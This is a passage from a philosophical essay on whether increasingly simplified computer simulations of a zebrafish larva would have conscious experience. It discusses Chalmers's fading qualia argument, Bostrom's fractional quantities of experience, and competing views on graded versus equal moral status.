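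Like most real simplifications, the step from level 5 to level 4 removes some detail that matters to the organization and some that doesn't. The integrate-and-fire equation doesn't reproduce every spike of a branching neuron, and leaving out neuromodulators changes how whole groups of cells respond. A change of speed is easier to deal with. The simulated mouse cortex runs much more slowly than a real one, so a circuit from it couldn't be expected to work when connected to a normal brain. But Chalmers points out that the experiment could use a slowed-down version of the brain, and he thinks it would be arbitrary if speed alone changed what an experience was like.

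Some philosophers think experience could be lost even when the formulas are perfect. In an interview on the podcast Mindscape, Block distinguished a role, a pattern of causes and effects, from its realizer, the mechanism that carries it out. An abacus and an electronic computer can do the same sum by different mechanisms. Block thinks such a difference might matter to experience, although it wouldn't matter whether the abacus was wood or iron. If the opening and closing of ion channels is one of the mechanisms that matter, a formula that only predicts the spikes omits it. But a level 5 simulation may omit it too, because no ions flow through the computer. Block compares consciousness to freezing, which a machine could simulate without freezing anything. His view therefore gives us reason to doubt that any simulated spectator has experiences, but little reason to think the detailed one is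 more likely to have them. He says he has no strong evidence for his view and finds it only as plausible as the alternative. *Do Computers Have the Wrong "Substrate" for Consciousness?* (2026) objects that it isn't always clear which property of living things such views rely on, or why that property should matter.

The argument is harder to apply when the programmer changes how the simulation works inside but keeps everything the spectator would say or do. Suppose a trained network like the level 2 fish's controller gradually replaces her simulated visual system and produces the same sentences. Halfway through, she still exclaims at the bright red uniforms. If believing something just means being disposed to speak and act in certain ways, she still believes that she sees bright red. She would then be as badly mistaken as Joe if her experience had faded, and Chalmers's argument would apply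 to her. But if believing something depends on what goes on inside a person, her belief may have faded along with her experience. In that case, her words would no longer express what she thinks, and she wouldn't be mistaken.

Searle's horror story also becomes harder to dismiss. What remains of the spectator's old visual system might register that it is losing its input, while the new network keeps producing her remarks about the game. Chalmers could tell Searle that there was no room for new beliefs because every part of the patient's brain was working as before, but that isn't true of the spectator. He also can't say that her mechanisms work just as well as the original person's, because they aren't the same mechanisms.

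Chalmers requires only a level of organization fine enough to determine behaviour, but his argument doesn't support reading this literally, because he makes Joe's error seem absurd by keeping the processes that produce Joe's judgements intact. A literal reading would let us treat a whole brain as a single component with a vast number of states. Almost any program that behaved the same way could then share that organization, and what happened inside it would hardly matter.

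The spectator's behaviour can't tell us whether she still sees red with the new network. *A Disproof of Large Language Model Consciousness* (2025) shows why, by setting out a dilemma for theories that researchers test by what subjects report and do. Any program can be replaced with the shortest program that turns the same inputs into the same outputs. If a theory predicts that this changes the experience, its prediction no longer fits the reports, which stay the same. If it predicts the same experience for every program that gives those outputs, the details of the original program don't matter, and the theory is trivial. The dilemma may be too harsh on theories of consciousness, since we could come to trust a theory in humans before applying it to an unusual program, but the point about behaviour still holds.

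Most coarse-graining also changes behaviour, and then the argument fails. Chalmers himself says that experience fades when people fall asleep, and as we go back along the evolutionary chain from people to trilobites. These cases don't trouble him because functioning fades too. A drowsy person doesn't believe that she is wide awake and having intense experiences. Dogs have less rich experiences of colour than people do, but they are also worse at telling colours apart. If merging leaves the spectator unable to distinguish crimson from scarlet, and she remarks that the uniforms all look alike, her experience may have become poorer without her being mistaken about it. But the argument can't show that it has become poorer, because she might see fewer shades, all of them vivid.

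Chalmers's argument against sudden disappearance is less affected, because it doesn't rely on anyone's reports. If the laws of nature contain no jumps, a series of merges that each change the simulation's functioning slightly shouldn't include one that takes the spectator from vivid experience to nothing. She should pass through faint experience, or through states where there is no definite answer to whether she has experience. But one merge could break a loop that the network needs to stay active, and experience might then collapse along with the rest of the network's activity, without any jump in the laws.

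Mogensen's alternative to fading is also weaker when merging changes what the brain does. He could say that Joe had no experience other than the original one because the overall pattern of activity never changed. A merged network that distinguishes three shades where the original distinguished thirty has a different pattern, so it might definitely have a simpler experience, rather than it being indefinite whether it has the original one.

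For Chalmers, two systems behave the same only if they share all their behavioural dispositions, including what they would do in situations nobody has tried. The five fish look alike on screen but can still differ in these dispositions. The level 1 fish has only the behaviours its author thought of, so it would probably respond differently from the larva to a predator with an unfamiliar shape. Because the cruder fish differ from the larva in their dispositions, the argument gives us no reason to think that they feel what the larva feels.

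### A fish that makes no judgements

Suppose the surgeon replaces a living zebrafish larva's 100,000 neurons with perfect chips. Halfway through, an electric shock that once caused severe pain causes only a twinge. The larva flees as fast as ever, but it isn't mistaken about its experience, because it presumably has no opinion about it. Chalmers limits his claim about reliable judgement to conscious beings "with the appropriate conceptual sophistication", which a five-day-old fish probably lacks. So the absurdity that was supposed to rule out fading doesn't arise for the larva, even though the chips preserve the organization exactly.

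Behaviour seems a poor substitute for the missing judgement. The halfway larva learns to avoid the place where it was shocked as quickly as if the pain had been severe, and this mismatch between feeling and action might seem strange enough to rule out fading. But an animal whose response is out of proportion to its pain isn't wrong about anything, and we have no independent measure of a larva's pain with which to check whether feeling and action usually match.

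Perhaps nothing can have an experience without being in a position to know about it. *AI and Consciousness* calls this luminosity and lists it among ten features that may be essential to consciousness, while arguing that nobody knows which of them are. If luminosity is essential and the larva can't know about its experiences in any sense, it has none for the chips to preserve. A weaker version requires only that a creature be in some sense aware of its experience. This might allow the larva to be conscious, but would leave it unclear whether the larva could be mistaken about its experience. Block denies that consciousness requires self-awareness. He said on Mindscape that he thinks animals and young infants are conscious without it, and that some simple organisms may have experience although they have little cognition. If he is right, the larva may well feel the shock, but its pain could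 fade without the kind of error that made Joe's case seem absurd.

A more promising approach is to apply the argument to humans first. If chips with the right organization could preserve a person's pain, then the chemistry of human neurons isn't what makes pain possible, and it would be surprising if the chemistry of fish neurons were. This inference assumes that pain depends on the same sort of thing in humans and fish. It is reasonable for anyone who finds the human argument convincing, but the doubts that Block and Schwitzgebel raise about Joe also apply to it.

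If the inference works, it may permit more coarse-graining in the fish than in the human, because a larva is disposed to do much less. A description of its brain could therefore leave out a great deal, perhaps describing only populations of neurons, and still determine all its behaviour. Chalmers's principle would then imply that a sufficiently exact level 3 fish feels the shock just as the larva does, if the larva feels it at all. But the simpler the animal, the less it can judge about its own experience, and the less the fading qualia argument supports the principle in its case.

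## Whether a degraded simulation contains less of the same experience

Bostrom (2006) argues in *Quantity of experience* that the quantity of an experience could fall to a fraction while its quality stays the same. If experience fades as a simulation loses detail, the simulation might therefore contain less of the same experience rather than the fainter or simpler one we might expect.

### Two identical brains

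Bostrom begins with two brains in the same physical state, each of which would produce an experience if the other didn't exist. On the view he calls Duplication, there are two experiences that feel alike. On the opposite view, Unification, there is only one experience, with two physical bases.

Bostrom's first reason for accepting Duplication is ethical. Suppose someone is deciding whether to copy a brain that is in severe pain. If Unification is true, the copy adds no pain, so the pain is no reason against making it. Unification has worse consequences if the universe is infinite, which Bostrom thinks quite likely. Random processes would then produce every possible human brain state somewhere, whatever anyone did. Under Unification, every possible pain would already exist, so torturing someone would add no pain.

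His second reason is that Unification would undermine an explanation of why measurements count as evidence. Astronomers measure the temperature of the cosmic background radiation at about 2.7 kelvin. In an infinite universe at that temperature, a few deceived observers would still see a reading of 3.1. If we count every instance of an experience, readings of 2.7 vastly outnumber readings of 3.1, which is why a reading of 2.7 is evidence about the temperature. Under Unification, each possible experience would occur only once whatever the temperature was, so this explanation would fail.

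Under Unification, whether a brain produces experience also depends on distant brains. A brain might start producing experience at 10:32 pm because it happened to enter a state that occurs nowhere else, and stop at 10:34 because some other brain, perhaps millions of years ago, had already been in the state it entered next.

Arnold Zuboff is the only defender of Unification that Bostrom found. Zuboff imagined two identical brains on an operating table exchanging matter bit by bit until they had swapped places. If you are one of these brains, you don't cross the table at any particular moment, so Zuboff concludes that you were on both sides all along. Bostrom replies that this is a puzzle about personal identity. At every moment there are two lumps of brain matter, each with its own experience, regardless of whom the experiences belong to.

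Bostrom defends the seemingly odd step of settling how many experiences exist by asking what would be wrong. He argues that such moral consequences are part of what gives the question its content, and that without them a physicalist could dismiss it as a matter of words. The argument from evidence is more persuasive because it doesn't rely on anyone's moral views. If Duplication is true, a thousand identical fish given the same shock in identical tanks have a thousand pains between them, provided each would feel pain if it were alone.

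### An insulator in the wires

To find out when a second experience begins, Bostrom assumes that a digital computer running the right program would have experiences. He imagines a computer made of copper wires that runs a mind together with its virtual surroundings. An engineer turns it into two computers in stages:

1. Signals pass along each wire as the program runs.
2. The engineer imagines a plane dividing each wire lengthwise. No current happens to cross it.
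3. She inserts a thin sheet of insulation where the plane was.
4. She moves the two halves of the machine far apart.

She divides the memory cells and logic gates in the same way. Given Duplication, the machine supports one stream of experience at the start and two at the end. Imagining a plane changes nothing, and moving the halves apart only separates parts that already work independently. Bostrom concludes that the second stream begins when the insulation goes in. Before that, current would have flowed around a blockage in the upper half of a wire through the lower half. Afterwards, each half works independently and could respond to different inputs.

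Tomasik (2013), in *Which Computations Do I Care About?*, notes that many people deny that the insulator doubles the experience, because the mind running on the computer wouldn't notice it. He doesn't find this conclusive, since no law conserves the amount of consciousness the way physical laws conserve energy. But he doubts there is a clear answer. Saying that "you" wouldn't notice already assumes how many of you there are, and he thinks the sense of self comes from parallel processes with no definite centre.

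In a companion essay, Reducing Suffering's *Is brain size morally relevant*, Tomasik explains that if splitting a machine in half doesn't double the total value, each half must be worth half as much as the original. A machine with wires twice as thick would then be worth twice as much, and brain size would matter in itself. He tentatively agrees with Bostrom that wire thickness matters little or not at all. He also cites Almond, who argues that redundancy in a computer's physical parts does add to the value of the mind running on it.

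A more basic reason for doubt is that the engineer's insulation doesn't change which currents flow, only what would have happened in other circumstances. Someone who thinks experience depends entirely on what actually happens in a system has no reason to think the insulation matters, and should also reject much of what Bostrom goes on to say about unreliable computers.

### Two gradual routes

The engineer could insulate the machine gradually in two ways. The first is to duplicate longer and longer segments of the circuit. If she duplicates each logic gate separately, and the outputs of each pair join before they reach the next pair, the two halves never act independently and there is still one stream of experience. A single gate is too simple to support an experience. But eventually a duplicated segment is large enough, and stays separate for long enough, that it would produce experience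 on its own. From then on, that part of the experience occurs twice. A simulated person might have two experiences of a red shirt but only one of a headache. With this method, no part of the experience occurs a fractional number of times.

On the second route, she runs a very thin insulator through the whole machine at once and then thickens it. Bostrom models an imperfect insulator as links between the halves, each letting a signal pass with probability *P* at any given time. There is one computer when *P* is 1 and two when *P* is 0. If the links open or close at random before the program starts and stay that way, the parts they leave separate count just as they did on the first route.

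In the difficult case, the links keep changing at random and, by an extraordinary fluke, none ever lets a signal pass. Even if *P* is only 0.5 and there are only 1,000 chances for a signal to cross, the odds against this are about 10^301 to 1. The halves then run as separately as if the insulator were perfect, so one could say that there are two streams. But Bostrom suggests that a system might run a program only if it does so with some reliability, and that a long run of luck merely mimics running the program. Reliability comes in degrees, so the number of streams might too, and he asks whether we should say that there are 1.78 of them.

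### A computer made of unreliable gates

The puzzle also arises for a single computer, so rejecting Duplication doesn't avoid it. An AND gate should output 1 if both its inputs are 1, and 0 otherwise. Bostrom imagines one that follows this rule with 95 per cent probability and sometimes picks its output at random. A computer made of such gates will usually go wrong, but suppose one happens to pass through exactly the states a perfect computer would.

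Whether it has run the program depends on why its gates are unreliable. Perhaps each gate contains a reliable mechanism that a chance device sometimes switches off. If none of the mechanisms was off during this run, the computer ran the program in the ordinary way. If some were off and the gates gave the right outputs by accident, it only mimicked the program. The most puzzling gates have no reliable mechanism inside them at all, only a tendency to respond in certain ways. Bostrom gives this example:

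| Inputs | Chance of output 0 | Chance of output 1 |
|---|---|---|
| 0, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 0, 1 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 0 | 0.99 | 0.01 |
| 1, 1 | 0.01 | 0.99 |

If a program needs just 1,000 operations on gates that are each 99% reliable, the chance that every operation comes out right is 0.99^1000, or about 1 in 23,000. Suppose this happens, and that a series of computers with worse and worse gates have equally lucky runs. In the last computer, the gates' outputs have nothing to do with their inputs, so the first computer runs the program and the last doesn't. Bostrom finds it implausible that a minute drop in reliability somewhere in the series could take a computer from a whole experience to none. The experience can't disappear part by part either, because every part of the program runs on equally unreliable gates. He concludes that the amount of experience falls smoothly while its quality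 stays the same, so that a computer in the middle might support 0.85 of a mind.

Bostrom says that a drop from 1 unit of pain to 0.3 reduces the amount of pain in the same sense as a drop from two subjects in pain to one. Ten computers that each supported 0.3 of a pain would contain as much pain as three reliable computers that each supported one, and the pain would feel equally bad in all of them.

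Bostrom gives no formula for the fraction. Let *r* be the probability that a gate gives the right output. One simple candidate for the quantity of experience is

q = 2r − 1

This is 1 for perfect gates and 0 for random ones, which have an *r* of 0.5. The gates in the table would give 0.98 of an experience, and a figure of 0.85 would require gates that are right 92.5 per cent of the time. But perhaps each of the program's *N* operations should reduce the quantity by the same factor:

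q = (2r − 1)^N

With 1,000 operations, the gates in the table would then give about two billionths of an experience. Both formulas fall smoothly from 1 to 0, and Bostrom's argument gives no reason to prefer either. One also can't simply use the probability of a lucky run, because Bostrom is asking about a run that has already gone well.

One could say instead that it is indefinite whether the middle computers run the program. Bostrom allows this, but thinks we could still replace the ordinary concept with a more precise one that permits fractional minds, which would require choosing a formula. He adds that his view is compatible with epistemicism, on which every system definitely has experience or definitely lacks it. The systems that have it could still have different amounts, just as sticks have different lengths.

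### The same red, but less of it

Bostrom thinks fractional quantities undermine the fading qualia argument, because Joe's experience could fade without his being mistaken about it. If only the quantity of his experience has fallen, he still sees bright red and is right to say so. Bostrom concludes only that the argument fails to show that a silicon brain would feel what the original did, not that it would feel nothing. He doesn't claim that quantity falls when people drift into sleep, because the quality of their experience changes then, and the two are hard to separate.

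Mogensen objects that we need to know what happens in the rest of the series of replacements. If the quality survives every fall in quantity, then Robot, who has no neurons left, is conscious, as Chalmers believes. If the quality survives until the last replacement and then vanishes, a vivid experience suddenly disappears. Chalmers gives reasons for ruling that out, and Bostrom never disputes them.

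Bostrom could answer that the last replacement removes very little. If a brain has 100,000 neurons and each chip that replaces one removes an equal share of an experience, the last chip removes a hundred-thousandth of it. The quantity of experience would then decline steadily to zero, without a jump. Vivid red does go from present to absent in one step, but the same happens when the last person in a crowd looking at a red shirt closes her eyes.

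The larger problem is that Bostrom describes a way for experience to dwindle without Joe being wrong about it, but gives no reason to think that Chalmers's chips would make it dwindle. In Bostrom's examples, the quantity of experience falls when components are unreliable or only partly separate. Chalmers's chips are perfectly reliable, and the surgeon who installs them neither joins two brains nor divides one.

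### Counting subjects

Schwitzgebel and Nelson argue in *When Counting Conscious Subjects, the Result Needn't Always Be a Determinate Whole Number* that experiences don't always come in neat bundles. They use "conscious subject" to mean a bundle of experiences that someone has together, like the taste of a cake and the memories it brings back. They apply Schwitzgebel's argument against a sharp line to a series of systems that ranges from one with no conscious subject to one with a single conscious subject.

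In the middle of the series, the number of subjects could be a definite fraction, or it could be indefinite whether there is one subject or none. Suppose that a global workspace of size 1,000 supports no subject, a workspace of size 2,000 supports one subject, and the sizes in between support definite fractions. At 1,500, the number is 0.5 if it rises in proportion to size, but about 0.58 if it rises with the logarithm of size. Schwitzgebel and Nelson admit that it isn't obvious what could make one fraction correct, so they defend only the weaker claim that the number can be fractional or indefinite. However, they know of no well-developed argument against fractions from anyone who shares their naturalism.

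They also consider overlapping minds. Two brains that have a million experiences each and share only the faint sound of a distant motor are plausibly two subjects. If they share a million experiences and differ only in whether they see a green dot or a red one, they are plausibly one slightly disunified subject. If the first pair gradually fused into the second, neither "one" nor "two" would be right at some stage.

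A single number can also be misleading. Schwitzgebel and Nelson imagine an AI system with a central computer in orbit and 200 robot bodies on a planet, each with its own processor. Depending on how well connected the parts are, the system might be one subject, 201 subjects or something in between, but describing it as "101" subjects would suggest that it is like 101 ordinary people. They compare such systems to a cloudscape, whose shape can be described precisely even when nobody can say how many clouds it has. A half-insulated computer may be similar. If so, 1.78 describes it poorly, even if its wiring is not vague.

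Ordinary hardware may already make simulated minds hard to count. Shiller (2025), in *How many digital minds can dance on the streaming multiprocessors*, points out that the processors that run chatbots often interweave the computations for many different replies. If each computation would be conscious on its own, it is unclear how to count them when they are interwoven. The same question would arise if a programmer ran a thousand simulated fish together on one of these processors.

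### Crude simulations and faulty ones

Bostrom varies how reliably a computer runs a program and how fully it duplicates the run. Removing detail from a simulation usually changes the program instead. A laptop runs the level 3 fish almost perfectly, so if that program produces an experience, the laptop produces one whole instance of it. That experience could be simpler than the larva's, but Bostrom's argument gives no reason to call it 0.3 of the larva's experience. By contrast, a level 4 fish running on unreliable logic gates could, on a lucky run, have exactly the same experience as a reliable level 4 fish, but in a smaller quantity.

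The level 3 fish cannot be treated as a level 4 fish with unreliable parts, because it stores only averages. None of its parts stands for a particular neuron, so none can get a neuron's state right by luck. Bostrom's reasoning requires the simulation to pass through the level 4 fish's states, which the level 3 fish never does.

Bostrom's reasoning applies more directly when a programmer replaces detail with randomness. Suppose she replaces each neuron's weakest inputs with random noise, so that at each millisecond the neuron has a 99 per cent chance of doing what it would have done with those inputs. The neurons then resemble the gates in Bostrom's table. But the chance that all 100,000 of them match the fuller model for even one millisecond is about 1 in 10^436. In practice, the noisy fish's neural activity would immediately diverge from the fuller model's, and any experience it had would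 be a separate one rather than a fraction of the other fish's.

The experience in a noisy simulation might not be fractional. Real neurons are noisy too, and it would be strange to conclude that a living larva therefore has less than one pain. A better view is that a program can include chance, and that a computer runs such a program fully if its parts have the right probabilities. The quantity of experience would then fall only when the hardware failed to follow the program, however crude or detailed the program was.

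Merging parts can reduce the quantity of experience if those parts were running independently. A hundred neurons that carry the same signal to the same targets are like duplicate gates whose outputs join immediately, so on Bostrom's view, replacing them with one node loses no experience. Almond's view of redundancy suggests that it might. But if the programmer has been running two complete, separate copies of the fish as a safeguard against errors, deleting one to save computing time halves the quantity of pain. The remaining fish feels each shock exactly as before.

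## Whether less experience means less moral status

Even if we knew exactly how much each simulated fish felt, we would still have to decide how much each one mattered. Someone who thinks experience decreases as a simulation loses detail might say that moral status decreases too. But they could also say that every fish that feels anything has the same status, just as two students with marks of 51 and 99 have both passed the exam.

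### Four combinations

*Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* points out that a theory of moral status can allow degrees in the property that gives a creature its status, in the status itself, or in both. If the property is experience, there are four combinations.

Peter Singer gives all sentient beings equal status, so their comparable interests count equally. If Simon's argument for a sharp boundary is also right, both experience and status are all or nothing. Tom Regan gives equal status to every "subject-of-a-life", roughly a creature with perceptions, memories, feelings and a welfare of its own. One creature can have more of these than another, but in Regan's theory this doesn't affect their status. The bioethicist Karola Kreitmair thinks experience is all or nothing, but that a creature has more status if it can have more kinds of experience. Tomasik (2014), in an essay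 on video-game characters, treats both sentience and moral importance as matters of degree.

| | Status is equal for all who have it | Status comes in degrees |
|---|---|---|
| Experience is all or nothing | Singer's view with Simon's sharp boundary | Kreitmair |
| Experience comes in degrees | Regan's view, applied to experience | Tomasik |

If the level 3 fish were a tenth as conscious as a living larva, it wouldn't necessarily have a tenth of the larva's moral status. Even if all conscious fish were equally conscious, some could still matter more than others.

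### Equal status above a threshold

The main reason to believe in a threshold is human equality. Adults differ in memory, reasoning and emotional range, but most people think they all matter equally. If status rose with any of these capacities, some people would matter more than others. John Rawls avoided this by basing equality on having a sense of justice and a conception of one's own good to a sufficient degree. Everyone who meets that minimum has the same status, however far they exceed it.

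But "enough" has to be some particular amount, and *Arbitrariness and the threshold for moral status* argues that nobody can justify the choice. If the 60,000th merge deprives a fish of its status, then shocking the fish wrongs it just before that merge but not just after, although the fish is almost identical. Physics explains why water freezes at 0°C, and examiners can set a pass mark by convention, but a moral threshold can't be explained in either way. Calling the threshold vague doesn't help much, because the vague zone has its own boundaries and a great deal depends on how we treat the creatures inside it.

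The paper proposes keeping the threshold but reducing how much difference crossing it makes to moral status. Suppose the threshold for some capacity is 5, and a dolphin scores 4, a three-year-old child 6 and an adult 10. Since there is no good reason to put the threshold at 5 rather than 4, the child's interests shouldn't count for much more than the dolphin's. If the child and the adult have equal status, the adult's interests can't count for much more than the dolphin's either. We therefore can't consistently believe both that all people are equal and that they rank far above every other animal.

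By the same reasoning, status should not drop sharply at any one merge unless that merge makes some other large change. The paper allows that a very basic property, such as consciousness, might appear only when its components fit together in a particular way. If a law of nature ended experience at the 60,000th merge, it would not be arbitrary for status to end there too.

Equal status is hardest to accept if experience declines gradually to zero. The last fish to feel anything would then be barely conscious but have the same status as the level 4 fish, and after one more merge it would have none. Richard Arneson raised a similar problem about autonomy by imagining a creature that sets itself a goal only three times in its life, each time to eat lunch. Few people would treat it as the equal of an adult human.

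### Counting some animals for less

Kagan, in *For Hierarchy in Animal Ethics*, defends graded status with two premises. The features that make a creature matter come in degrees, and a creature with more of them should count for more unless something prevents it. A fly has minimal agency and perhaps minimal sentience, a dog has much more of both, and a person has more still, so Kagan ranks people above dogs and dogs above flies. He calls the opposing view, that there is only one moral status, unitarianism. If a dog and a person suffer equally bad pains, a unitarian thinks the pains matter equally, but Kagan can give the dog's pain less weight. He doesn't intend this to excuse people's treatment of animals, which he calls "a moral horror of unspeakable proportions".

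Kagan's premises seem to imply that some people have higher moral status than others, since people also differ in their capacities. He answers that moral rules should suit agents with limited knowledge and motivation. We couldn't reliably sort creatures into a hundred levels, so the best rules will probably have about half a dozen levels, with all ordinary adults at the same level. He suggests, as an illustration, that fish might share a level with reptiles and many birds. We would normally place an animal by its species and make exceptions for individuals with unusual minds, such as a snake with the abilities of a cat.

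These rules would work poorly for simulated fish. Species is a useful shortcut because it usually indicates what an animal's mind is like, but all five fish look like zebrafish larvae on screen, and some may have no mind at all. The type of simulation would be a better guide, and the programmer already knows it. We could give cell-by-cell models one level of status and models of whole populations a lower one. We would be choosing the gap between the two levels for convenience, and it wouldn't show that the fish themselves changed abruptly.

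### Equal weight for smaller interests

In *Moral Status* (2021), DeGrazia and Millum explain many of the same judgements without ranking anyone's moral status. They think that all and only sentient beings have moral status and that comparable interests count equally, but that different creatures have different interests. Confining a person to a house usually harms her more than it would harm a cat, because she has plans and relationships that require more freedom. But if she and the cat feel the same amount of pain, their pain matters equally.

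DeGrazia (1991) accepted equal consideration but found it staggering to deny differences in status. He thought that without them, there would be no more reason to save a person than a trout when only one could be saved. He weighed the arguments on both sides in *Moral Status As a Matter of Degree?* (2008). He and Millum now explain such choices by how much each creature would lose by dying. Timmer also argues that beings with radically different interests and rights can have equal status.

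DeGrazia and Millum object that defenders of graded status haven't explained why a complex creature's pain should matter more than an equal pain in a simple one. They also think the ranking is hard to limit to differences between species. If monkeys rank above turtles because their minds are more complex, then people with more complex minds should rank above other people. If only humans are exempt from the ranking, defenders have to explain why. On a graded view, humans with severe cognitive disabilities would also count for less than other humans. Kagan partly accepts this implication, although he thinks the fact that these humans could have been persons raises their status.

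Graded status may also count the same limitation twice, a worry that the philosopher Nicolas Delon raises about Kagan's view. Suppose a crude fish feels a fifth as much pain as a larva does from the same shock. Equal consideration already gives the fish's pain a fifth of the weight of the larva's. If we also give the fish a fifth of the larva's status because its mind is simple, its pain counts a twenty-fifth as much as the larva's.

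The two theories differ most over a fish with a simple mind and severe pain. The level 3 fish might be like this, because averaging needn't weaken its pain. Equal consideration gives its worst pain the same weight as an equally bad pain in a person, while graded status gives it much less. Equal consideration seems right here, because if the pain is as bad for the fish as it would be for a person, it is hard to see why the pain should matter less just because the fish can't reason or make plans.

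DeGrazia and Millum argue less convincingly that insects, if sentient at all, are probably "not very sentient", so we needn't go to much trouble to avoid harming them or to find out whether they feel anything. But a creature with few kinds of feeling could still have strong ones. They also reserve rights for creatures with some awareness of themselves over time, so under their theory we may trade off the interests of simpler creatures against one another. Small harms to a million simulated fish could then outweigh a large harm to one animal.

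### The richness of an experience

In *Problems with Sentientist Politics*, Valadez argues that an undifferentiated idea of sentience can't justify giving all sentient animals equal standing. In *The moral status of conscious subjects*, Shepherd gives a more detailed account of how their experiences might differ in value. He thinks an experience is good or bad in itself only if it includes a feeling, such as the painfulness of pain or the gnawing of boredom. If it does, everything else in the experience can also affect how good or bad it is. Distress at watching a loved one suffer can be worse than a similar feeling about a character in a film.

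Shepherd thinks a creature's capacity for valuable and disvaluable experiences depends on how rich its experiences can be. Richness depends on how many different properties the experiences can have, how many of those properties can combine in a single experience, and how well the experiences make sense together over time. If moral status varies with richness, merging a fish's neurons could lower its status by leaving it with fewer distinct sensations, even if its strongest pain stayed as strong as before. Shepherd expects large jumps between very different kinds of creature, but says nobody yet knows how to measure them. He also doubts that full moral status exists, because richness has no obvious upper limit.

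Tomasik thinks that only the conscious processes involved in good and bad feelings matter. On his view, we could remove the rest of a brain without caring about it any less, provided it stayed conscious. So if a programmer simplified a simulated fish's vision but left its pain unchanged, the fish could lose status on Shepherd's view but not on Tomasik's.

Kreitmair writes about brain organoids, small clusters of human brain tissue grown in the laboratory. One could decide how much protection an organoid needs by measuring how conscious it is, and the perturbational complexity index might provide such a measure. Researchers stimulate a brain with a magnetic pulse and calculate the complexity of its electrical response. Patients in a vegetative state score below 0.31, minimally conscious patients score between 0.32 and 0.49, and patients who are conscious but almost completely paralysed score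 between 0.51 and 0.62. Under this approach, an organoid with a higher score would get more protection.

Kreitmair objects that consciousness has no levels for the index to measure. She thinks moral status depends instead on what a creature can experience. In her view, a creature that can experience only light and dark is as conscious as one that can have a thousand different experiences, but the death of the second would be a greater loss. A single score can't show what an organoid experiences, and Kreitmair doubts that theories linking experience to particular brain activity could do so in enough detail. She concludes that scientists need some other way to decide how to protect organoids.

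Lee's comparison with mass shows that Kreitmair's argument against levels of consciousness isn't decisive. Her objection to relying on a single score is stronger, and it also applies to fidelity. Two fish simulated at 50 per cent fidelity could differ greatly in how much they matter if one had lost most of its colour vision and the other most of its pain. But counting kinds of experience has a similar weakness. A creature with a thousand experiences, none of them good or bad, might have no stake in what happened to it. Kreitmair leaves open whether good and bad feelings deserve special weight.

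### Experience without feeling

A fish simulation could lose its capacity for good and bad feelings before it lost its sight, for example if pain depended on neuromodulators that the programmer left out. In *Sentience and Moral Status*, Chalmers argues that a creature without such feelings can still have moral status. He imagines "Vulcans", named after the unemotional characters in *Star Trek*, who consciously perceive, think and pursue goals such as advancing science, but never feel pleasure or suffering. He thinks it would be wrong to kill five Vulcans to save one human, and monstrous to kill one to save an hour of driving.

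Chalmers supports this judgement with a dilemma about people whose feelings are extremely faint. If these people matter about as much as anyone else, then the tiny difference between faint feelings and none matters a great deal, which is strange. If they matter much less, then real people with a narrow emotional range matter less than others, which he also considers monstrous.

DeGrazia (2022), in *Robots with Moral Status?*, disagrees. He thinks a being that finds nothing pleasant or unpleasant can't care what happens to it, so nothing can be done for its sake. A being that does care about its goals, he argues, will tend to feel frustrated when they fail, and so is sentient. Chalmers replies to this kind of objection that neuroscientists distinguish wanting from liking and think either can occur without the other, so a Vulcan could want something without any feeling. DeGrazia holds his view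 tentatively, and allows doubters to amend it so that a conscious being with values but no feelings has moral status.

A fish that could see but not feel would have less claim to moral status than a Vulcan, because it probably wouldn't consciously think or judge anything important. It would be more like a blob imagined by the philosopher Declan Smithies, which sits on the ocean floor and occasionally experiences brightness and nothing else. Smithies denies that the blob has moral status, since nothing we do can make its life go better or worse. Chalmers tentatively suggests instead that any experience gives a creature partial status and that conscious thought gives it full status. He expects this to make little difference for real animals, because those that are conscious probably have feelings too. But a programmer could remove a simulated fish's feelings and leave its sight. The fish might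 keep partial status, but the most obvious reason not to shock it, that shocks hurt, would no longer apply.

### Deciding how much to care

Most of these philosophers treat what a creature feels as a fact we might discover. Tomasik thinks that once we know how a system works, there is no further fact about where suffering begins. In his view, we choose which physical processes to call suffering and how much to care about them. He compares suffering to justice and freedom, which are also complex concepts with unclear boundaries. Since many systems resemble a suffering animal to some extent, he suggests caring about each in proportion to the resemblance.

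Tomasik extends this concern to characters in video games. In *Doom 3*, computer-controlled enemies turn to face their opponents and move into position to attack. In some other games, characters keep track of their own health and act to protect it. Tomasik sees these as faint versions of having goals and a welfare. He suggests that if human sentience is a boulder, the sentience of game characters at the time he wrote might be a grain of sand. He thinks these characters might be comparable to plants, and a few elaborate ones might approach the simplest insects.

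He gives much less weight to appearances. A programmer can make a character squint and scream without giving it anything like the processes that make an injured person do so. A recording of a game matters less than the game itself, because a character in the game would have reacted differently if the player had struck it somewhere else. By these standards, the level 1 fish gets a tiny weight for steering by its danger scores, and making it grimace would add almost nothing. DeGrazia, by contrast, assumes that any being with moral status has a substantial amount of it. He thinks a canary matters too much for us to cage it just because we like pretty birds.

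To judge resemblance, we need to decide which interpretation of a program is the most natural. Tomasik proposes a rough formula:

P(interpretation | algorithm) ∝ P(algorithm | interpretation) × P(interpretation)

The interpretation that the fish is in pain scores well if someone who set out to program a fish in pain would be likely to write this program, and if creatures that behave this way because of pain are common. The interpretation that the fish enjoys shocks and flees to savour them one at a time scores worse, because few creatures do that and nothing in the program corresponds to savouring. The formula therefore ranks pain above pleasure, but it doesn't measure how much we should care about a pain this crude.

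This seems to make the gradient of concern arbitrary. One person could give the level 3 fish half the weight of a larva, another could give it a millionth, and neither would be mistaken about any fact. Anyone who profits from running simulations also has a reason to choose the smaller number. DeGrazia and Millum distrust popular opinion about animals partly because people benefit from believing that animals matter less.

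Tomasik accepts one constraint on the choice, that things that differ only in trivial ways should receive similar concern. Suppose this means that no single merge may change our concern by more than a ten-thousandth of what we would feel for the level 4 fish. Concern then can't vanish at the 60,000th merge if it was still high just before. But the constraint allows concern to fall steadily to nothing over 10,000 merges or over all 99,000, or to stay the same throughout.

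The constraint also depends on what counts as trivial. If the 60,000th merge ended the fish's pain, the difference between that fish and the one before it wouldn't be trivial, however little of the program had changed. So the constraint rules out a sudden drop only for those who already agree with Tomasik that there is no further fact about whether the fish is in pain. Anyone who thinks there is such a fact should base their concern on it, even if that means caring a great deal about one fish and not at all about the next.

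## Estimating the expected moral weight of a simulated organism

Someone deciding whether to shock a simulated fish usually won't know whether it feels anything, or how much. They can still estimate its expected moral weight, which is the sum of the weights it might have, each multiplied by its probability. Researchers already make such estimates for farmed animals. Simulations are harder, because a programmer can build in the behaviour that would be evidence of feeling in an animal, and because on some theories no program feels anything, however detailed.

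### Welfare ranges of farmed animals

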